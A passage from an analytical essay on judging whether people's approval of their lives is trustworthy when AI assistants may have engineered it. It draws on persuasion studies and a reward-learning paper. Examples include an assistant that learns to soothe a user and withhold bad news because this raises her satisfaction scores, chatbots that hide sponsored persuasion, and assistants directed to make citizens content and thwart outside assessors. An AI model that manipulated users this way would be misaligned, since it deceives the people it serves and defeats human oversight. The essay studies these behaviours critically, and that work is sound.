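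Eight weeks of hints had very little effect. They moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, whereas a single openly persuasive conversation moved another group's by 0.36. In a vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the hints would have shifted an estimated 1% of votes and the open conversation 21%. Four in ten users in the first group never saw a mention of basic income. Users whose habits gave the chatbot more openings heard more of its arguments but were no more persuaded. Users in the first group also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased than the control group did, and were slightly less willing to keep using it.

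The experiment is strong evidence that a company could not secretly steer a population on one policy by adding a line to a chatbot's instructions. It is weaker evidence that a company could not raise people's approval of their own lives, because users rarely bring up basic income, but a chatbot could suggest that things are fine as they are whenever someone complains about a boss or a bad night's sleep. As Velez and colleagues acknowledge, their instructions were also deliberately restrained, and a determined company could train a model to be more persuasive.

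### When people hand over their judgement

AI can also change what people want without being told to. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people to describe a recent emotional experience to either an AI or a human stranger for five minutes. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. Some people who had originally asked for a human said they would choose an AI after talking to one. In a separate 28-day study of 981 people, daily conversations with AI shifted preferences from humans towards AI, but only when the conversations were personal.

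Some of this may be learning. After talking to the AI, people rated it as more supportive and less judgemental than they had expected, and it would be odd to discount a preference because someone had tried the alternative. But people can grow attached to whatever they use often. In *Tailored to you* (2026), participants felt closer to a chatbot with each session, whichever version they used. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for talking to artificial characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. It links sustained AI companionship to lower well-being through less contact with people. Nobody assigned these users to have companions, so other changes in their lives could explain part of the link.

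Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for people giving up their own judgement in 1.5 million real conversations with Claude, the chatbot made by Anthropic, where several of the researchers work. They had AI models look for three risks: that the user would come to believe something false, let Claude make their moral judgements, or let it make decisions that depended on their values. Severe examples of each appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Moderate or severe examples were much more common in some areas. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed at least one of the three risks at that level, as did about 5% of those about society and culture.

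Users typically asked for this. They wanted to know whether they were in the wrong or whether a partner was manipulating them, and they rarely argued with the answer. Some later regretted sending messages that Claude had written, saying things like "it wasn't me". But Sharma and colleagues found no case in which a user had visibly made a moral judgement that wasn't their own.

That offers only limited reassurance, because the method could detect such a case only if the user expressed regret in the same conversation. A user whom Claude had completely persuaded would feel no regret. Endorsement tests miss thorough adaptation for the same reason.

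### What nobody has measured

None of these experiments measured whether AI can make people approve of their own lives or their society, or whether such approval would survive years of exposure. The longest follow-up came ten months after a short conversation, and the longest controlled exposure was eight weeks. The participants also had friends, newspapers and other websites that could contradict the AI. People who had heard only the AI since childhood might respond very differently.

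A rough calculation shows why persistence matters. In the earlier invented case, 90% of people with good lives and 30% of people with bad lives approve of them. In the contest with human persuaders, 48% of the people who had opposed the AI's position supported it right after the conversation. If AI could win over the same share of people who disapprove of their own lives, approval would rise to about 95% among people with good lives and 64% among people with bad ones, and the likelihood ratio would fall from 3 to about 1.5. If only a seventh of this effect lasted, as in the follow-up, the ratio would be about 2.6.

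The 48% is probably much too high for people's approval of their own lives. A man can change his mind about a planning law in ten minutes because he has hardly thought about it, whereas he has daily evidence about his own life. But a system that talked to him every day could renew the effect before it faded. The experiments so far make engineered approval plausible enough to take seriously, though they don't show that anyone could produce it across a whole society.

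### How a system can raise the score by changing the person

Approval can also grow without anyone planning it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes an imaginary AI that can expose a man, Bob, to conspiracy theories. Bob hates the first exposure, so the AI loses 100 points. But that exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he gives the AI 100 points for each one after that. If the AI aims to maximize its points over more than two rounds, its best strategy is to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist.

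The same thing could happen with approval. Suppose Nadia's AI assistant gives her the local news, and its score each month is how satisfied she is with it. It can report the news plainly, or it can soothe her by leaving out the bad parts and telling her how well things are going. The old Nadia wants to know what the council is up to, so she gives plain news 2 points and soothing −10. One month of soothing changes her. The new Nadia gives soothing 10 points and plain news −5. A year of soothing therefore earns

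−10 + 11 × 10 = 100,

while a year of plain news earns 12 × 2 = 24. Soothing has the higher total from the third month on. The ranking depends on which Nadia does the judging.

| Whose preferences count | A year of plain news | A year of soothing |
|---|---|---|
| The old Nadia's, for the whole year | 24 | −120 |
| The new Nadia's, for the whole year | −60 | 120 |
| Those she has in each month | 24 | 100 |
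| Those she has at the end of the year | 24 | 120 |

Nobody in this example wants to deceive Nadia. The designers may sincerely want her to be satisfied, and the assistant doesn't need an opinion about the council. During training it tries different approaches and keeps the ones that score well. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this result for cases where a person's preferences can change from one set to another but not back. If the person can be more satisfied in the long run after the change than they ever could be without it, a system that plans far enough ahead and maximizes satisfaction as people feel it at the time will change them.

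Some evidence suggests that real users reward this kind of behaviour. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with a moderate or severe risk of users losing their own judgement got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation. Companies use ratings like these to train chatbots. The higher ratings don't show that the chatbots had changed what those users wanted, since some people may like being told what to do.

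Counting only the preferences Nadia had at the start would fix her case, because the assistant would then report plainly. But if she had already been the new Nadia when it arrived, it would go on soothing her and try to soothe away any doubts she developed. An assistant built this way for the women of Mahabubnagar would have taken their old contentment as its goal.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible goals and find that each either encourages unwanted influence or makes the system too cautious. The most cautious goal allows only actions that every version of the person would consider at least as good as the AI doing nothing. This protects the old Nadia. It would also have forbidden violin lessons for the girl who hid her violin and now plays in an orchestra, if as a child she would have preferred no lessons. Her case can have the same numbers as Nadia's, so an assessor can't tell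 from the numbers which change was an education.

### Judging a course of events by the preferences at its end

*Constructive Alignment* proposes limits on how AI may influence people's preferences. The limits are "meta-preferences", here meaning preferences about how one's own preferences may change. One of them, reflective endorsement, requires that a person not look back on what happened with too much dissatisfaction. In symbols,

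D(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε.

Here τ is the whole course of events, including what the AI did, and θ_T is the person's preferences at the end. D measures how dissatisfied she is with τ, given those preferences, and is high if she wishes that something easy to change had gone differently. The tolerance ε is the most dissatisfaction the rule allows.

Successful engineering would pass this condition. At the end of the year, the new Nadia gives what happened 120 points and a year of plain news −60, so she has little to be dissatisfied with. The condition would catch an assistant that soothed her clumsily and left her annoyed, but not one that won her over completely. The paper notes that the result depends on when one asks, and mentions asking over a period instead. That would help only if the period included a time before she changed.

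The proposal has four other constraints, and an AI would have to meet them all:

- *Inner coherence* limits conflict between a person's passing wants, practical goals, identity and values. An assistant that changed only Nadia's moods might fail, but one that also changed her values would pass.
- *Bounded influence* limits how far and how fast an AI may move people's preferences, compared with how they would have developed under some baseline. Nadia's assistant reversed her preferences in a month, so it would probably fail.
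- *Epistemic integrity* forbids the AI to make people's factual beliefs less accurate where those beliefs shape what they want. The assistant fails if Nadia comes to believe that the council has cut nothing. It might pass if it told her only true things and persuaded her that the cuts don't matter, because the rule doesn't cover moral disagreements.
- *Empowerment* requires the AI to keep a person's options open when it is unsure what she wants. The new Nadia's wishes are clear and stable, so this would protect her less than it protected the old one.

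Bounded influence is the most useful of these against engineered approval because it doesn't rely on what the changed person thinks, but somebody has to choose the baseline. If the baseline is life without the assistant, the rule counts the whole change in Nadia. If it is life with the soothing assistants everyone else uses, the rule may count almost none of it. The paper also concedes that a baseline without intervention works badly where people's preferences already reflect harm, such as discrimination or addiction. The programme in Mahabubnagar, for instance, changed women's preferences a great deal, so the rule could count against it.

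The AI's overall aim is also broader than satisfaction. It is meant to improve a person's true well-being, which in the paper includes objective aspects of a good life as well as getting what one wants. An assistant that kept Nadia cheerful while the council closed her clinic could fail by that standard. But according to the paper, nobody can observe true well-being directly, so the AI has to estimate it partly from her behaviour and feedback, both of which it can influence.

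An assessor can use the idea of meta-preferences without the mathematics. Before Nadia gets her assistant, the assessor can ask which changes in herself she would accept and which she would want someone to stop, and write down her answers. If Nadia said she never wanted to stop caring about what the council does, her later contentment conflicts with a wish the assistant did not produce. An assessor cannot get answers that predate the assistant from someone who has had one since she learned to talk.

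## Apply the tests to a civilization whose approval was engineered

Suppose an assessor visits five civilizations, and in each one 95% of people say they approve of life there. Unlike a real assessor, she knows how people live and why they approve, so she can see where each test goes wrong.

- *A* is sick. People drink dirty water and live to 52 on average. A ruling council controls everyone's AI assistants, which tell people that coughing and tiredness are a normal part of life.
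- *B* is comfortable. Ten years ago its council secretly instructed the assistants to make people like things as they are. People can still weigh arguments and change their minds, but nobody has told them about the instruction.
- *C* is as comfortable as B, but people there have had assistants since they learned to talk. The assistants shaped people's standards and the way they see their own lives. Anyone who finds out what the council did is grateful.
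- *D* has the same laws, hospitals and schools as C, and its people hold the same opinions. They got these opinions from parents, teachers, friends and newspapers, and nobody set out to make them approve.
- *E* is a group of windowless space stations with no animals, and no plants except tanks of algae. Visitors pity the residents, who are in fact healthy, well educated and close to their friends. At eighteen they all spend two years elsewhere, and most choose to come back.

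No experiment has yet shown that AI could do what the councils of A, B and C do. But Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) argues that a dictatorship with very advanced AI would probably look more like C than like a country of secret dissenters. People would endorse their leader because someone had designed them to. A ruler certain that nobody would rebel would not need to watch or control them, so an assessor can't count on finding secret police there.

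### Seven tests, five civilizations

In the table, "discount" means that the test gives a reason to give people's approval less weight, and "accept" means that it gives none.

| Test | A: sick | B: hidden persuasion | C: shaped from childhood | D: not engineered | E: space stations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt | Accept | Accept | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Dworkin | Discount | Probably discount | Discount | Accept | Accept |
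| Christman | Probably discount | Discount if the history would repel people | Probably accept | Accept | Accept |
| Sen | Discount | Accept | Probably accept | Accept | Accept |
| Nussbaum | Discount | Discount on political control | Discount on political control | Accept | Probably accept |
| Khader | Discount | Accept | Probably accept | Accept | Accept |
| Terlazzo | Probably discount | Probably accept | Discount | Depends on the alternatives | Accept |

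Frankfurt's test is no help here, because people in all five civilizations approve of being content.

A is the easiest to judge. Its people say they feel well, but an outside doctor could check by testing the water and counting the graves. They fall below Nussbaum's threshold for health and Khader's minimum for a good life. Christman's test gives a less certain result. Most sick people would be furious to learn that the council had hidden their illnesses, but the council might have prepared them for the news, as C's did. On Terlazzo's test, their contentment is adapted if they never had a live and valuable alternative. Most of them probably never thought of a healthy life as something they could have, though a woman with cousins in a healthier country might have.

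The people of E are the most likely to have their approval wrongly discounted. Nussbaum's list includes living in relation to animals, plants and nature, and a tank of algae hardly meets that standard. But the adults are free to move somewhere with forests, so they have this opportunity and turn it down. Only the children lack it, and Nussbaum has less confidence in this item than in others. An assessor who applied the list rigidly would show the residents the disrespect that Terlazzo warns about. An assessor could also misuse Sen's advice to consult outsiders by trusting the visitors' pity over what the residents say, even though outsiders who pity disabled people have often been wrong about their lives.

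### Hidden persuasion of people who can still reflect

The people of B reason well, so whether they pass Dworkin's test depends on what counts as undermining reflection. They pass if only damage to their ability to reason counts, such as the effect of a drug, but fail if hiding relevant facts also counts, because they would take an assistant's praise of the council less seriously if they knew the council had ordered it. The second reading seems better because Dworkin wanted to exclude manipulation, which often works on people whose judgement is sound. In an experiment in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), for example, people chose a sponsored product 40.7% of the time after chatting with a model that hid its attempt to persuade them, compared with about 20% expected by chance.

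An assessor could carry out Christman's test in B by picking half of the districts at random, switching the persuasion off there, and telling the residents what the assistants had been doing. Suppose that a year later approval is still 95% in the other districts but has fallen to 70% in these. About 25 points of the approval then depended on the persuasion or on not knowing about it, and the remaining 70% deserves much more weight. She should also switch the persuasion off in a few districts without an announcement, because the announcement may make some people so angry with the council that they rate everything else in their lives lower too.

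B's approval passes Khader's test because people there live well. It probably passes Terlazzo's too, since the adults formed most of their preferences before the persuasion began and could always read about other ways of life.

B does worse on Nussbaum's test. Its citizens can vote, but the council influences whether they ever become dissatisfied with it. Goldstein and Salib's *Liberalism Forever* defends democracy as a way to govern the far future partly because it corrects errors. Voters can remove a government when they see that things are going badly, even if they don't know which policy is best. Hidden persuasion weakens this ability, even though citizens keep the right to vote. The assessor should therefore be most suspicious of what people in B say about their government, and less suspicious when they say they enjoy their gardens.

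The verdict on B would be different if its people had agreed to the persuasion beforehand. *Moral Responsibility, Manipulation Arguments, and History* (McKenna 2012) uses the example of Ulysses, who chose to be tied to a mast so that he could listen to the sirens. He couldn't leave once they began to sing, but he still listened freely, because his freedom derived from the earlier choice. If the citizens of B had held an honest debate and voted to let their assistants cheer them up unannounced, their approval would be partly their own doing, though still poor evidence of how good B's schools are.

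B may also become more like C over time. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* that people lose abilities they leave to AI. They cite a study of doctors who, after using AI in colonoscopies for several months, found fewer precancerous growths when they worked without it. They predict an end state called "preference inversion", in which people experience their dependence on AI as a preference rather than a loss. They describe the evidence so far as "convergent rather than conclusive", but an assessor who found good judgement in B should still check again every few years.

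### The same opinions with a different history

C and D are the hardest to tell apart, because their people would answer almost any question about their lives the same way. McKenna discusses a similar pair invented by Mele. Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and loves it. Her colleague Beth values many things above philosophy, for reasons she has refined over years. Their dean secretly hires brainwashers, who erase Beth's competing values and give her Ann's. On reflection, Beth now approves of her life, just as Ann approves of hers.

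Frankfurt would treat the two women alike, and McKenna argues that Frankfurt's critics have not refuted him. One critic, the philosopher Robert Kane, cites *Walden Two*, B. F. Skinner's novel about a community that conditions children to want only what they can have. The community's founder calls it "the freest place on earth". Kane objects that the members' purposes are not their own, because their conditioners created them. McKenna explains the idea that history matters by comparing it to sunburn, since two burns can look identical but only one caused by the sun is a sunburn.

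Anyone who takes this view has to explain what makes D's history better than C's, since the people of D didn't choose their upbringing either. Mele distinguishes between requiring a responsible person to have a certain kind of history and requiring her only to lack a certain kind. The second requirement might exclude a history of influences that bypassed her ability to assess them. But a three-year-old in D can't assess what her parents teach her any better than a three-year-old in C can assess what her assistant teaches her.

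Cyr would drop all historical conditions on responsibility. People can be responsible for actions that come from a character they got entirely by luck, and Cyr sees no relevant difference between them and people who got their character from manipulators. *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* describes an alternative view, on which it matters whether the influence bypassed a person's control over her mental life. On that view, C differs from D only to the extent that the assistants bypassed people's judgement more than D's parents and teachers did. This is a matter of degree, so the line is as hard to draw here as Symons and Pennings found it in hospitals.

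As with Brian and the cult, the assessor can set aside this dispute about responsibility and ask what we can learn about people's lives from their approval. If hospitals got worse, people in D would complain and the approval rate would fall. In C, the assistants would persuade people that the decline didn't matter, and approval would stay at 95%.

The assessor can look for this difference in past events. Suppose that in one district of each civilization, a flood once closed the main hospital for a year. If approval fell from 95% to 75% in D's district but only to 94% in C's, she has a good reason to discount approval in C, even if she doesn't know what the assistants told people.

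D might fail this check too. If its newspapers and preachers would have praised life just as warmly in a worse country, its approval is no better as evidence than C's, even though nobody planned it. Assadi argues in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* that competition can change what people value without anyone choosing the change. Farming societies displaced hunter-gatherers because they could feed more people from the same land and so tended to win fights over it, even though early farmers were more malnourished and diseased. The farmers' descendants may well have thought farming was the only proper way to live.

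C's council is still more likely to mislead an assessor than a tradition would be, because the council can react to her. If it learns that she uses floods as a test, it can tell the assistants to let approval dip for a few months after the next flood.

Because the council engineered the approval of C's people, that approval can't give it a right to go on ruling them, just as a job applicant can't rely on a reference he wrote himself. But the people of C still have the right to decide how they live, and an outsider who forced them to live differently would also wrong them.

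### Contested verdicts on C and D

Of the seven tests, only Dworkin's separates C from D directly. The assistants shaped the standards that people in C use when they reflect, in order to control the result. D's teachers also shaped standards, but they had no plan to make everyone approve. A pupil in D who decided that the country was badly run would have upset some of her teachers, but no assistant would have worked every day to change her mind.

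C's approval probably passes Christman's test because the council made people grateful for their own history. It would also meet the reflective endorsement condition in *Constructive Alignment*. An assessor could reject the approval because the assistants distorted people's reflection, but then the verdict no longer depends on how people react to their history, as Quante noted about upbringing.

On Sen's approach, people in C and D may hold the same positionally objective view. If the assessor defines a person's position in C as "having had such an assistant since childhood", nearly everyone in that position approves. Health measurements won't distinguish the two civilizations, because both are healthy. But Sen notes that in richer countries inequality between men and women may show up in housework, childcare and professional ambition rather than in death rates. An assessor in C could likewise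 look at who does the dull work and who gets a seat on the council. If the people with the worst jobs were as enthusiastic as everyone else, she could investigate why.

Nussbaum's test discounts C's approval on political control for the same reason as B's. It might also discount C's approval on practical reason, if people there are less able than the people of D to criticise their own way of life. The assessor could ask both groups to make the best case for living differently. If people in C can't do it, they lack an ability that D's people have, even though the two groups agree about how to live.

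C probably passes Khader's test because people there live well. It would fail if basic flourishing included forming one's own view of a good life. Khader wants residents to settle such details through discussion, but C's residents would probably settle them the way their assistants had taught them to.

Terlazzo's verdict depends on which lives people could realistically imagine choosing. C's laws let people emigrate or start an opposition party, but if the assistants have made both seem ridiculous since childhood, people could never realistically imagine doing either. If children in D never meet anyone who lives differently, Terlazzo would not give their preferences full deference either. Her test would then give the same result for C and D, although only C's approval was engineered.

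### Engineered approval does not make a life bad

Whether someone engineered people's approval and whether their lives are bad are separate questions, and all four combinations are possible.

| | People live well | People live badly |
|---|---|---|
| Someone engineered their approval | B and C | A |
| Nobody engineered it | D and E | Mahabubnagar before the government programme |

Dworkin's test bears only on the first question, so it can't distinguish A from C. Sen's comparison with physical condition bears mainly on the second question and can't distinguish C from D. An assessor who used only Dworkin's test might conclude that the people of C need rescuing, while one who used only Sen's might tell C's council that it did nothing wrong.

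Someone could object that people in B and C don't live well, however comfortable they are. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, points out that people's choices are not always independent evidence of their welfare, because AI systems may become good at satisfying wants that those systems helped to create. That is a reason to distrust the choices as evidence, but a want that somebody else created can still be good for the person who has it. For example, a violinist whose mother made her practise can be glad that she now wants to play.

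A thought experiment in *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments*, adapted from the philosopher Richard Arneson, strengthens the objection. It involves someone who loves her spouse, her friends, philosophy and mountain biking. A pill would remove these attachments and leave her wanting only to read about science, which she could do happily for the rest of her life. Many people would probably refuse the pill, even if they were sure it would leave them satisfied. The adults who lived in C before the assistants arrived could have refused the persuasion for the same reason, but their grandchildren don't have that reason because they never had the earlier attachments.

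So if life in C is worse than life in D, it must be because C lacks something that is good for people whether or not they miss it, such as an honest government or a chance to make up their own minds. That is plausible, and Nussbaum would agree, but it needs an argument beyond proof that the council engineered people's approval.

### What 95% approval is worth

If people would approve of their lives 95% of the time whether those lives were good or bad, the likelihood ratio is 95/95 = 1. Their approval then doesn't change the odds that their lives are good, whether a survey asks a thousand people or a million.

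Disapproval from the other 5% would be equally uninformative if the persuasion failed at random, with a ratio of 5/5, which is also 1. The assessor should still listen to their reasons, because some can be checked. For example, if a man says his three brothers all died before fifty, she can look for their graves.

She can learn about people's lives only from evidence that the persuasion didn't create. Suppose an outside team spends a week with a citizen, examines her health and finds out what happens when she says no to somebody. Assume, for illustration, that 90% of people with good lives pass this check, and so do 20% of people with bad lives. The table starts from even odds that the citizen's life is good.

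| Evidence | Probability if her life is good | Probability if her life is bad | Chance her life is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval that nobody engineered | 95% | 40% | 70% |
| Engineered approval | 95% | 95% | 50% |
| She passes the outside check | 90% | 20% | 82% |
| She fails the outside check | 10% | 80% | 11% |

In a civilization with engineered approval, the last two rows give the assessor's final estimate, because approval gives her no further evidence. If she thinks there is a 50% chance that the approval was engineered, she should expect 67.5% of people with bad lives to approve, the average of 95% if it was engineered and 40% if it wasn't. Approval alone then raises her estimate of the chance of a good life to about 58%.

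The persuader may also interfere with the check. Suppose the council can guarantee a pass for half the people the team visits, for example by coaching them. People with good lives now pass 95% of the time and people with bad lives pass 60% of the time, so a pass raises the chance of a good life only to about 61%. A failure still lowers it to 11%. The council has no reason to fake failures, so the people who fail are those whose results it didn't alter. An assessor who suspects interference should therefore trust bad results more than good ones.

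The check also has to measure the right thing. A medical examination would be enough to reveal what is wrong in A. Nearly everybody in C would pass one, including people whose lives lacked something else, so we would learn almost nothing from it about what might be missing.

### How a persuader could corrupt the evidence

Each test relies on evidence that a determined council could tamper with.

| Test | Evidence it needs | How a council could corrupt it |
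|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt | People's answers about which desires they want to have | Persuade them to approve of their own contentment |
| Dworkin | Records of who influenced people, and how | Delete the records or keep the instructions vague |
| Christman | People's reaction to an accurate history | Tell them a flattering version first |
| Sen | Health measurements and views from other positions | Change what counts as illness, or choose the outsiders |
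| Nussbaum | Whether people can use each capability | Keep the rights but make people unwilling to use them |
| Khader | Open discussion, and similar people who changed their minds | Let the assistants guide the discussion |
| Terlazzo | Options that people could imagine taking | Offer many options and make them all look silly |

Records of influence are the best evidence that approval was engineered. An assessor would want the instructions the assistants followed, the scores the developers trained them on, and a sample of their conversations. But a careful council would write only instructions that sound harmless, such as "help people feel settled". There may also be no incriminating instruction to find, as in Nadia's case.

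The assessor can avoid this problem by studying what the assistants do. She could have volunteers make the same complaints about a closed clinic to C's assistants and to assistants from another country. If C's assistants nearly always talk people out of the complaint while the foreign ones help them write to the council, the instructions hardly matter. But an assistant might recognise a volunteer and behave better than usual.

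Health statistics are harder to falsify completely, because families know who has died. But a council could stop counting tiredness as a symptom, or move the sickest people to a district the assessor never visits. Over many years, it could improve whatever she measures and neglect the rest. If she judged civilizations only by life expectancy, a council might keep people alive in pain. She should take her own random sample, use her own instruments, and change some of the measurements between visits.

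Dissenters are useful because they see the same life from another position. But the council could persuade them one at a time, and it might leave a few foolish ones alone to make dissent look foolish. People can also protect their own opinions from change. Forethought describes someone who wants to obey a religious teacher and wants to keep wanting this. A citizen of C who was similarly attached to her assistant might refuse to hear about the council's plan, so there would be no reaction for Christman's test to assess.

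Outsiders are independent only if the same system hasn't persuaded them. If one company makes the assistants for C and all its neighbours, a neighbour's praise of C adds very little evidence. If C's council rules everyone, there are no outsiders left. Forethought notes that a world government would not face a pressure to change that has mattered throughout history, and that a dictator would never have to meet anyone who disagreed.

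Goldstein and Salib are more hopeful. They argue that a group can avoid unwelcome moral truths in the long run only if isolation doesn't weaken it against its competitors, and that a well-known argument for permanent lock-in assumes a single institution with uncontested military and economic power. If they are right, C would have trouble keeping out the ideas of strong neighbours, if it had any. But they say their argument depends on open exchange tending towards truth and not just towards ideas that spread well. Persuasive AI could make that condition fail.

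When there are no outsiders, the best remaining evidence may be letters, court records and complaints from before the assistants arrived, which show what people cared about then. An assessor would want copies that the council had never held, because an AI could quickly rewrite an archive.

### Require every test or use them in sequence

An assessor who accepted approval only if it passed all seven tests would discount A, B and C. She would also discount D if its children grew up without alternatives, and E if she read Nussbaum's item on nature strictly. Adding more tests makes it harder for both engineered and sound approval to pass.

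A simple model shows the size of the trade-off. Suppose she has three kinds of evidence, with independent errors: records of influence, health statistics, and the testimony of dissenters and outsiders. Each one wrongly flags 10% of the civilizations whose approval deserves full weight and misses 30% of those whose approval she should discount.

Under the strict rule, she discounts approval if any of the three kinds of evidence raises an alarm. When a civilization's approval is sound, the probability of no alarms is 0.9³ = 0.729, so she wrongly discounts the approval of 27.1% of such civilizations. She misses an adaptation only if none of the three kinds of evidence raises an alarm, which happens with probability 0.3³ = 0.027.

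If she uses the tests in sequence, an alarm only leads her to investigate more closely. Suppose the investigation is wrong 10% of the time in either direction. The table shows the errors among 1,000 civilizations of each kind.

| Rule | Wrongful discounts | Missed adaptations |
|---|---|---|
| Discount after any alarm | 271 | 27 |
| Investigate after any alarm | 27 | 124 |

The sequence makes 244 fewer wrongful discounts than the strict rule but misses 97 more adaptations. If the two kinds of civilization are equally common, the strict rule is better only when a missed adaptation is more than about two and a half times as bad as a wrongful discount.

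If a civilization could keep its values forever, a missed adaptation in C could be permanent. Forethought argues that leaders who secure their power for ten years could use that time to secure it for another twenty, and so on. But a wrongful discount could be permanent too, for example if outsiders closed E's stations and resettled everyone under a blue sky. The rule should therefore depend on what the assessor plans to do next. One alarm is enough to justify sending more doctors to A or asking C for its records, but not replacing a government.

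The independence assumption makes both rules look more reliable than they are, because a council that can corrupt one kind of evidence can often corrupt the others. If all 1,000 cases came from civilizations with engineered approval, and councils could corrupt all three kinds of evidence in 20% of them, the strict rule would miss about 222 adaptations instead of 27. A fourth kind of evidence that the council also controlled would hardly reduce that number, so the assessor would do better to find one source the council can't control.

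 The 222 consists of the 200 civilizations whose councils corrupt everything, plus 2.7% of the other 800.

An assessor of the five civilizations can sensibly start with physical measurements, because they are cheap and don't depend on anyone's opinion. They reveal the trouble in A, and would have done so in Mahabubnagar, where nobody had engineered people's approval. She then looks for signs of engineering, such as approval that has never fallen when conditions got worse. D and E pass, so she gives their approval its normal weight and doesn't ask anyone in E to justify living without trees.

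In B, she tells people about the persuasion, has it switched off, and asks them again. In C, a second survey would still show 95% approval, and she would have to judge people's lives without relying on it. She could ask the council to let some of C's eighteen-year-olds spend two years abroad without their assistants, as E's young people do, and to choose them by lottery from volunteers. The volunteers who weren't chosen would be a fair comparison group. If most of those who went came home and still approved after seeing how other people live, their approval would be the first evidence from C's own people that the council hadn't simply produced.
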